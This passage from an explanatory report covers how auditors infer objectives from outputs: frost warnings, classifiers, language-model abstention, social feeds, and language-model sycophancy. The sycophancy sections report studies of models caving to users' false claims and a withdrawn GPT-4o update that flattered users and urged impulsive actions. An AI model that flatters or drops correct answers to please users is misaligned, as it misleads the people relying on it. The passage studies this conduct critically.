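Suppose that frost occurs on 20% of nights and the service warns on 80%. The chance of frost was above c on every night with a warning, so frost must occur on more than 0.8c of all nights. It occurs on only 20%, so c can't exceed 0.25. A miss is therefore at least three times as bad for the service as a false alarm. The lower limit on c is negative here, so it doesn't narrow the range of c.

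Comparing the warnings with the outcomes narrows the range. If frost followed 24% of the warnings and occurred on 4% of the nights without one, the threshold c lies between 0.04 and 0.24, so the service treats a miss as between about 3 and 24 times as bad as a false alarm. The range stays wide because the auditor doesn't know how close the borderline nights were to the threshold. An auditor who could see the probability the service calculated each night could locate the threshold almost exactly.

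All of this assumes that the service's probabilities are right. A service that warns too often because its model exaggerates the chance of frost would look as if it put extra weight on avoiding missed frosts.

Monostoriné Grolmusz applied these limits to analysts' recommendations on shares in Goldman Sachs and 3M, comparing each recommendation with the share's performance against the market over the next month. The results depended heavily on how "hold" was classified. Counting it as "sell" made the analysts look more willing to issue a mistaken "sell" than a mistaken "buy", and counting it as "buy" gave the reverse in almost all cases. An auditor would need to know what analysts mean by "hold" before drawing conclusions about their motives.

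### Inferring goals from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the same problem for agents that make any kind of choice, by looking for a reward that would explain what they do. The related field of inverse optimization looks for an objective that makes the observed decisions optimal. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2017) points out that the best choice stays the same if the objective is transformed in a way that preserves the ranking of the options. The data can therefore show at most which choices are best in each situation, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

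The problem is worse if the agent makes mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) treats behavior as the product of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions. Any behavior fits many combinations of the two. A website that always adds five percentage points to the home team's chances may be pursuing clicks skillfully, or pursuing accuracy but overrating home teams. It could even be trying to drive readers away and doing so very badly.

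Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior isn't enough to identify its goal, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. For example, the agent might have no goal and follow a fixed rule that produces its behavior, or it might perfectly pursue the goal of acting exactly as it does. To rule these out, the observer has to assume something about how the agent makes mistakes, and the observer can't get that assumption from the behavior alone.

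An auditor trying to infer a forecaster's objective often doesn't know what the forecaster privately believes. If the website's internal model gave the home team 55% and the site published 60%, we could reject the explanation that it overrates home teams. Records of the internal estimate would show the difference. Without them, the auditor could ask the forecaster to bet privately on the same matches, as long as nothing else depended on the bets.

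Later work shows that an assumption about how an agent makes mistakes can help recover what it values. A common assumption is that the agent usually chooses the option it values more, and does so more reliably when the difference in value is larger. Under the standard formula, the logit rule, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time values A one unit more than B. But this requires knowing how noisy the agent's choices are, because a difference of two units with twice the noise would also produce 73%.

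Even if the noise is known, the reward may remain ambiguous when choices have consequences over time, because a reward now can substitute for one later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, provided the agent's goal stays the same. For a published forecast, a change of audience could serve as the second environment.

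Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues add that in practice the true objective may not be among the candidates, and the data may contain errors. A candidate that fits past choices closely may then predict new ones badly. Testing it on situations left out of the estimation can reveal this, but good predictions don't prove that the objective is correct.

### Checking a classifier against its training loss

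A trained classifier's loss function is often on record, so an auditor can check whether the outputs fit it. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) does this for a neural network that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. The paper uses revealed preference, a method economists devised to test whether a person's choices are consistent with stable goals.

One such test asks whether changing the outputs in a systematic way would have lowered the loss. Suppose that developers make an error on a pneumonia case count nine times as much as an error on a healthy one, and train the network with a logarithmic score. If the true chance of pneumonia is r, the best output s satisfies

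s/(1 − s) = 9 × r/(1 − r)

A patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia should therefore get a score of 50%. If 10% of the patients with that score are ill, no other score for them would reduce the training loss. An auditor who took the scores for probabilities might still conclude that the network was badly calibrated or exaggerated the danger. If 30% of them were ill, changing their score to 79% would reduce the loss, and the network would fail the test.

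Comparing networks trained with different weights can provide a further test. A network has limited capacity, so heavier weights on pneumonia may change which features of an X-ray it learns to detect, as well as how it scores them. If swapping two networks' predictions would lower their total loss, at least one network did not learn what best suited its own weights. Caplin, Martin and Marx found that the pneumonia predictions were consistent with a model in which the network trades a lower loss against a cost of learning, and they estimated that cost.

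Passing these tests doesn't rule out losses other than the recorded one. Developers who gave every case equal weight but trained on data with nine times the normal odds of pneumonia would get the same scores. An auditor could tell which method the developers used by examining the training data, or by retraining the network with only the weights changed.

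## Experiments that change a language model's audience

Strumpf had to search a bookmaker's records for pairs of matching bets. With a language model, an auditor can create matching pairs by asking the same question several times and changing only the information about the user. The user might state no opinion in one version, favor a particular answer in another, and claim to be an expert or to have money at stake in others. The auditor then measures how often the answer changes or how far its probability moves. If the prompts contain the same evidence, a model with only an accuracy objective should answer them all the same way.

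Researchers have mostly used this paired-audience test to study sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. This preference is a likely cause of sycophancy because developers use human judgments to train assistants.

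A user's stated opinion can by itself have a large effect on a model's answers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested models with statements such as "I believe the answer is X", where X was always wrong. The models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026). To tell how much the opinion changed the answers, an auditor also needs to know how often the models would have chosen X without it. Some experiments avoid this problem by using only questions that the model first answers correctly.

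### How far an accurate model should move

A user's opinion can itself be evidence, and a model that ignored it would sometimes be less accurate. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and a model is 80% sure of A, which makes the odds on A 4 to 1. The user says B, and is right about 70% of the time on such questions. This user says B in 30% of the cases where A is correct and in 70% of the cases where B is correct, so by Bayes' rule the new odds on A are

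4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71

This is a probability of 63%. Accuracy would therefore explain a drop in the model's estimate from 80% to 63%, but if the estimate drops to 40%, the last 23 points need another explanation, which could be approval-seeking.

Researchers often measure these movements in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because the same evidence then moves every belief by the same amount. This user's opinion justifies a movement of 0.85, but the drop from 80% to 40% is a movement of 1.79, about twice as large.

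The calculation assumes that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If both learned the answer from the same encyclopedia, the user's opinion adds little evidence. The result also depends on the number of possible answers. If there are four, and the model's remaining probability and the user's mistakes are spread evenly over the alternatives, confidence in A should fall to 57%.

An auditor who doesn't know how reliable the user is can still compare how often a model gives up confident answers and less confident ones. An objection from the same user should lower a model's confidence in an answer from 95% to 89%, or from 60% to 39%, so an accurate model would keep the first answer and abandon the second. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different stages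 of training. When a user objected and named another answer, most of the models trained to act as assistants gave up confident answers as often as less confident ones. That is hard to explain as sensible deference, unless a model's confidence in an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right.

### Separating the user's opinion from anyone else's

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, corrected for the information in an opinion by comparing how models responded to a user's opinion and to a third party's. They asked models for probabilities on moral judgments, cultural judgments and forecasts of how a negotiation or other conversation would end, based on only part of it. Each model gave a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named outsider who believed the outcome would occur, and then with the user stating that belief ("I believe"). They count any shift beyond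 the one produced by the outsider's opinion as sycophancy.

The table shows the average movement in log-odds for four of the models. The last column converts the total movement into a probability for a model that started at 50%. (The two parts don't always add up exactly to the total.)

| Model | Movement for an outsider | Further movement for the user | Probability after the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
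| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 54% |

All four models shifted their answers further toward an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from an outsider, but most of GPT-4o mini's shift occurred regardless of whose opinion it was. The two Llama models responded almost entirely to the user's opinion.

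The last column is also the accuracy users would need to justify the whole movement, which is 60% for GPT-4o mini and 76% for the smallest model. Without a record of the users' accuracy, we can't say that either model moved too far. The comparison with an outsider helps only if the user and the outsider are equally well informed, and a user may know more than a stranger about a negotiation they are part of. The comparison could also understate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues note that quoting only one outsider may hint at the user's own view, in which case the first column would already include some sycophancy.

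Their second measure tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. They ask the model how likely the outcome is, and how likely new evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence. This target gives the user's opinion no weight, so the measure counts even reasonable deference as an error. A push from the user can also make a forecast better by accident. GPT-4o mini's typical error rose by about 10 percentage points where it had overreacted to the evidence, and fell by about 10 where it had underreacted.

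Correcting for the effect of third-party opinions can hide a problem as well as reveal one. When Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent probabilities, the extra movement caused by a user's opinion, beyond that caused by an outsider's, fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the movement caused by an outsider's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total effect of a user's opinion fell by only a third.

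*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses claims about topics such as the size of social media's effect on teenagers' anxiety, where a typical user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't. The probability an accurate model expresses should therefore hardly depend on the user's view. For each of 349 claims, other models wrote 32 prompts in the voice of users with different views, and automated judges removed prompts that offered new evidence. The judges also estimated the probability expressed in each prompt and response. The score is the slope of the model's log-odds against the user's, multiplied by 100.

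In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 1, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, Gemini 3.7 Flash 16 and GLM-5.2 28. If a model that scored 28 gives a neutral user an estimate of 50%, it would give about 60% to a user who believes 80% and about 40% to a user who believes 20%.

All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. Writing what a user asks for isn't always sycophantic, so Botas and colleagues kept only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered, such as a medical report. Even so, an auditor who gives one audience a question and another a task may be measuring the difference between the requests.

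The scores rank models more reliably than they measure the amount of pandering. Every model's score on tasks was 6 to 34 points higher with one judge alone than with the other alone, though the rankings barely changed. A model that never changed its answers, whatever the evidence, would get zero, the best possible score.

### Hiding the answer from the user

In these tests the user is both the source of the opinion and the reader of the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) separated these roles in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models answered correctly and added a user's claim in favor of a plausible wrong option. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases they told the models that only factual correctness would count.

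The false claim moved the answers by a similar amount whether or not the user would see them. A model that ignored the instructions about the audience would give the same result, so Shapira and colleagues checked that the models had understood those instructions. They asked the models who would receive the answer and added a game in which the best choice depended on who received it. In one version, choosing "RELAY" earned a model 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while choosing "SAFE" earned 0.4 points in either case.

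Other results from the same experiments also suggest that the models treat claims as evidence. The models followed the user more often than an unnamed acquaintance, but less often than a professor or a textbook. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt said the source had been right 90% of the time than when it said 50% or 20%.

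That ordering is sensible, but it doesn't show that the models moved by the right amount. If a model is 80% sure of A in a choice between A and B, a source that says B and is right 90% of the time should reduce its confidence in A to 31%. If the source is right only 20% of the time, its claim should raise that confidence to 94%, because the source is usually wrong. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as an ideal and don't calculate a target for each question. An auditor could calculate one by recording the probability the model gives each option before adding the claim.

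A model that resists users may also resist good evidence. On questions where the suggestion was correct half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. A test with only false suggestions would make Opus 5 look simply more accurate.

The private-grader result is evidence against the idea that these models agree in order to please someone who is watching. It is weaker evidence about approval-seeking in general because, according to the instructions, approval would earn nothing in either condition. It also leaves open whether a model that earned approval during training would keep agreeing with users when no one could reward it.

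### What silence implies about the cost of errors

A model can manage its exposure by declining to answer. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, silence earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k. A model with probability p of being right can expect to earn

p − k(1 − p)

by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty it should always guess. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

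An auditor can use the same formula in reverse, as with the frost warnings. A model that answers only when it is more than 75% sure behaves as if an error were three times as bad as a right answer is good. The threshold doesn't show whether the model is protecting users from bad advice or its developer from blame. To find out, an auditor would have to vary those two risks separately.

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this encourages false answers, because a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one gave even minimal credit for expressing doubt.

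They also showed how this scoring can lead developers to reject an improvement. They had models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's share of right answers from 49% to 42% and its share of wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. The model looks worse if judged only on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 for each error, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

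Stating the scoring rule in the prompt changed behavior too. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5 the rule that corresponds to a penalty of 1, its score without the double-checking rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. These two models, along with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by never answering. They may have given the penalty too little weight or overestimated their chances of being right. (All four have since been superseded, and newer models may do better.)

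Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried to distinguish these explanations by also asking models how confident they were. They set penalties for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. On a set of very hard exam questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67%, although the threshold was at least 91%. Its average loss, scaled by the size of the penalty, was 0.54, but would have been 0.09 if it had answered only when its stated confidence met the threshold. Overconfidence alone therefore can't explain its failure to abstain, at least if its stated confidence reflected what it believed.

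The stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, as an accuracy objective requires, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. A model that stated lower probabilities under a larger penalty would be hedging, like the pundit who believes 70% but prints 60%. An auditor can therefore test for both forms of exposure management by changing only the penalty, which should affect whether the model answers but not the probability it states.

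Models can also abstain for reasons unrelated to the penalty for errors. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 checkpoints of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although it is equivalent to raising the penalty from 1 to 9. An auditor who inferred the penalty from the abstention rate would wrongly conclude that the formatting instruction had raised it sharply and that the higher threshold had not.

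Moon also looked for decisions that no fixed level of confidence could explain, such as declining a question at a threshold of 50% but answering it at 90%. Without the formatting line, such decisions affected up to 40% of a checkpoint's questions. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that a proposed answer was right, so uncertainty about their own knowledge wasn't the only problem.

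### Which measure of confidence to use

To infer from a model's abstentions what penalty it attaches to errors, an auditor needs to know the confidence on which the model acts. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first asked four models 1,000 four-option questions without letting them abstain, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option. In a separate step, they asked each model to rate its confidence in words. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain, and estimated the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. If this were 40%, the implied penalty for an error would be 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, of the reward for a right answer.

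Confidence does seem to influence whether a model abstains. One model, Gemma 3 27B, abstained less when Kumaran and colleagues strengthened its internal signal of confidence and more when they weakened it. But the threshold they estimated depends partly on the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

When they instead gave the models an explicit threshold, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose but didn't follow it exactly. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. With four options, the most likely one must have a probability of at least 25%, so a model with consistent probabilities would have answered every question.

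Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's option probabilities and its confidence ratings in words each helped predict when it would abstain, even after accounting for the other. An auditor who uses only one measure may therefore get the penalty for a wrong answer wrong. If a model abstains below 40% confidence by one measure and below 80% by the other, the implied penalty is 0.67 or 4 times the reward for a right answer.

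Calibrating the measure against actual results makes the numbers comparable only for similar questions. Moon calibrated models' assessments of their own answers on one set of trivia questions, then used the calibrated assessments to decide which questions to answer in another set. At a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than never answering. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

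The inferred penalty for a wrong answer also depends on whether it is calculated from the model's confidence or its actual accuracy. Suppose that a model answers whenever it believes it has at least a 75% chance of being right, but at that confidence it is right only half the time. Its confidence implies a penalty of 3, while its accuracy implies a penalty of 1. The first is the penalty the model seems to act on, and the second also reflects its overconfidence. An auditor studying motive needs the first, even though the second is easier to check.

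### Misunderstandings and habits

A model may misread a change of audience as a change in the question. A doctor and a patient who ask about the same drug may need different details, and a user who states an opinion may seem to want arguments for it. Comprehension checks like those of Shapira and colleagues help, but small changes in wording can affect responses even when the meaning stays the same. In Moon's tests, models abstained on 35% of questions under one paraphrase of a rule and 10% under another. An auditor should therefore use several wordings for each audience and check that responses differ more between audiences than between wordings. Having people judge the responses would be another useful check. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that research on sycophancy has not evaluated how people perceive the responses.

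Even when a model does respond to its audience, it may be following a learned habit rather than pursuing an aim. Yao and colleagues found that base models, which have learned only to continue text, rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but that every checkpoint with further training did drop answers. This fits the explanation that training on human approval produces sycophancy, which many people also suspected when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. But the further training may have taught the models only to give way after an objection, not to seek approval.

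A model that agrees out of habit should behave differently in unfamiliar situations from one that seeks approval. The approval-seeking model should agree less when the user can't see its answer or has said that they value being corrected. The model with the habit would agree as often as before, as the models in the private-grader test did.

Shapira and colleagues also found signs that agreement with users is partly a side effect of the ability to learn from reliable sources. In two small open models, they set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights, choosing ones that supported sycophancy. The models then agreed with users less, but were also less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources. When the researchers searched instead for weights that supported learning from reliable sources, about a third of those they found were also in the sycophancy set.

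*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes cases in which a model's written reasoning argues for one conclusion but its final answer is the opposite. If the user's opinion had served only as evidence, we would expect it to change the reasoning as well as the answer. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, so these cases suggest, but don't prove, that the model was trying to please the user.

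The answers may show little of the difference. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally common kinds. The models' internal activity separated the three kinds perfectly. But that activity also reflects the prompt, so differences between the situations could partly explain the result, which doesn't by itself show that the models had three different motives.

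## Evidence from chatbots and feeds in public use

Experiments on prompts can measure how a model responds to its audience, but not what its developer trained it to do. For a few systems in public use, a company has disclosed part of that by explaining a failure or publishing its code. Researchers can then compare the documented objective with what users saw.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to VentureBeat (2025), the model uncritically praised virtually any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update worsened an existing tendency to flatter. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* reports that GPT-4o was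 already much more flattering than OpenAI's o3 model.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the update's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. According to its fuller account, OpenAI trains a model by rating its responses with several reward signals and making the highly rated ones more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

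A small change in such a mixture can have a large effect. Suppose that the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.7. If feedback has weight w, training favors the flattering answer when

0.8 + 0.7w > 1.0 + 0.5w

or when w is above 1. Raising w from 0.9 to 1.1 would reverse the preference. An outsider who saw the answers could tell which side of 1 the weight was on, but not much else about the formula.

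The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it while others kept the old version. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarizes a New York Times investigation, which found that the company overruled concerns from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the investigation, reports that engineers had built many versions of the update and that the rate at which people returned had become an important measure.

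Audience response therefore served both as a reward signal in training and as a reason to release the resulting model. If a company trained many models only for accuracy but always released the one that brought back the most users, its released models would still tend to be the more pleasing ones, and the reason would not appear in the training records.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if A/B results looked good. Neither account gives a figure for how sycophantic the model was before or after.

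### Whether outputs would have revealed the cause

A paired-audience test could have detected the increase in flattery, but it would not have identified the new reward signal as a cause. Observers at the time could also plausibly have blamed the system prompt, a developer's hidden instructions to a model. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quoted a leaked version that told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had also blamed a system message with unintended effects. In its fuller account, however, OpenAI describes the new prompt only as a quick way to reduce the harm before it restored the old model, and Willison (2025) later called the prompt a temporary fix.

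A drop in flattery after a prompt change does not prove that the old prompt caused the flattery, because a new prompt can suppress a tendency that came from training. An auditor with access to the old and new models and prompts could test all four combinations. Suppose the old model agrees with 20% of users' false claims under the old prompt and 25% under the new one. If the new model agrees with 45% under the old prompt, training is the main cause of the increase.

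To find out which part of the training was responsible, someone would have to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different change each time. OpenAI had all the records but wrote only that its changes "may have played a part".

The case also shows why it matters whether an auditor uses "objective" to mean what the company intended or what the training rewarded. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. But the company trained the model partly on user approval, and the model behaved as though approval mattered more than candor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". An auditor could have correctly inferred from the outputs that user approval had influenced the training, but it would have been wrong to infer that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic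 model, at least if the Model Spec reflected the company's real intentions.

### How a feed turns predictions into an order

Social media feeds don't publish their predictions, but they use them to decide which posts to show first. X (2026) describes its "For You" feed in the notes to its published code. For each post, a model predicts the probability of 15 actions by the user, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author. The feed then ranks posts by

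score = sum of (weight × probability of action)

with further adjustments, for example to avoid showing too many posts by one author. Desirable actions have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones.

Such a feed combines two of the objectives. Its model has to predict users' actions accurately, but the feed uses those predictions to get a response from users. None of the 15 predictions is about whether a post is true.

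The weights determine which responses count most in the feed's ranking. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites an analysis that found a reply counted 27 times as much as a like when Twitter (now X) published code in 2023. Suppose that post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.06, so A ranks first. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.58, so B ranks first.

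An auditor who knew these probabilities and saw B first could conclude only that the platform weights a reply more than six times as heavily as a like. Without the probabilities, the auditor couldn't conclude even that, because B would also come first under equal weights if its chance of a reply were above 7%. The public counts of likes and replies are response data, as are the betting shares that some bookmakers publish, but they don't show how much weight the platform gives each type of response.

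### Engagement compared with what users say they want

To tell whether a feed serves users' wishes or only their reactions, an auditor needs posts for which the two differ. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for such posts on Twitter. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts each user followed. Users then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

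The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean a random post from the ranked feed was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. The difference of 0.06 in what readers wanted corresponds to only about 52%. The ranked feed also showed more partisan posts and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each.

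The political posts are the most informative because, by users' own account, the ranked feed did worse on them than no ranking. Twitter's internal experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. A feed that aimed to show people what they say they want should not have produced both results, unless it was bad at predicting what they want. Twitter's code makes poor prediction a less likely explanation, since it shows that the feed ranked posts by predicted engagement.

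The distinction between engagement and stated preference isn't complete, because some engagement is also a stated preference. A user who clicks "not interested" is telling the platform what they don't want, and an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute found that the 2023 formula gave such negative feedback a high weight. But users rarely click it. If the chance of a click is 0.1%, a weight of −100 subtracts only 0.1 from a post's score, which a 10% chance of a like with a weight of 1 would cancel out.

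Knowing a platform's aim doesn't always make its outputs predictable. In a study by Milli and colleagues, the ranked feed left readers feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because platforms choose rankings that bring people back.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by choosing the ten posts each user most wanted from the roughly 20 collected. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's ranked feed. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking posts by stated preferences still optimizes for an audience response, as did OpenAI's training on thumbs-up ratings. Because the simulation had only about 20 posts per user to choose from,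 half of them selected for engagement, it can't show what a platform could achieve by choosing from all its posts.

### A randomized test of X's feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random. Some participants also used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds, which collected 268,532 posts from each.

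The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one. That fits ranking by engagement, but the ranking may itself cause part of the gap, since posts shown to more people have more chances to collect likes. The experiment provides more direct evidence. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one engaged with X more, by 0.14 standard deviations.

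The ranked feed also changed which sources people saw. The share of posts from news organizations was 15.5 percentage points lower, and the share from political activists was 5.9 points higher. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 points higher, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher. Among political posts, the conservative share rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents.

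At least three explanations fit this political tilt. Conservative posts may have drawn more reactions, so a feed optimized only for engagement would promote them. The company may have favored them deliberately. Or the feed may have favored some other trait that was more common among conservative authors, such as a paid subscription. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found a similar tilt on Twitter well before Elon Musk bought it, so his politics are unlikely to be the whole explanation. To tell the three explanations apart, an auditor would have to compare conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted engagement and subscription status.

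The experiment also showed a weakness in using a chronological feed as the neutral comparison. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Afterwards, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the ranking on also moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no detectable effect. So for someone who has used the ranked feed for years, the chronological feed already reflects some of the ranking's influence, and comparing the two tends to understate it.

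### What X's published code confirms and omits

The code released in 2023 confirmed that paying subscribers got a boost, which people "sort of knew" already, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, and it showed the size of the boost. It multiplied the score of a subscriber's post by four for users who followed the author and by two for everyone else. An audit of feeds could not easily have recovered those numbers, because subscribers may also write more engaging posts. The code was released a few months before Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment, so a boost of this kind could explain part of the tilt they found.

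The feed's aims are harder to infer from later releases. Bekavac and Mayer examined the roughly 615,000 lines in the repository after X updated it in 2025. They worked backward from the feed that users see and found 13 points at which the running code depends on something X didn't publish. The models that predict engagement are missing. All 30 ranking weights default to zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere. With the defaults, the weighted sum would be zero for every post, so the code shows which actions X can reward but not which ones it does reward.

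The 2025 release still contains parts of the 2023 system that the current feed no longer uses, including a boost that helped verified authors reach people who didn't follow them. An auditor who searched the files for the word "verified" might report that boost as active. Bekavac and Mayer found that the explicit boosts are gone or inactive, but that an author's subscription status is still an input to the ranking model. The model could have learned to raise or lower scores because of it. X could settle this by scoring the same posts with and without the subscription marked.

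The political tilt is equally hard to check. When X switches on the relevant system, its language model Grok labels posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for collecting statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. But a model trained on users' reactions can favor one side's posts without a political label if those posts draw more reactions.

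In 2026 X published the code for a rewritten feed algorithm, which uses a Grok-based model to learn relevance from users' past behavior. The company says it has removed every hand-engineered feature. Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers this release less transparent than it looks, because earlier versions showed some preferences directly in the code. By May, X had added a small trained model that outsiders can run, but its notes still gave no values for the weights. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

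### Changes in legal exposure

If a system manages exposure, its outputs should change when the company's legal risk changes, even if the facts do not. For example, if a new law makes wrong medical answers more costly, a chatbot's developer may make it more cautious even though the medical evidence is the same. To show this, a researcher needs measurements of the outputs from before and after the law, and a way to rule out ordinary updates as the cause.

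The GPT-4o withdrawal doesn't meet these conditions. The model's behavior changed within days while the facts stayed the same, but OpenAI was responding to user complaints and mentioned no legal threat in its accounts of the withdrawal.

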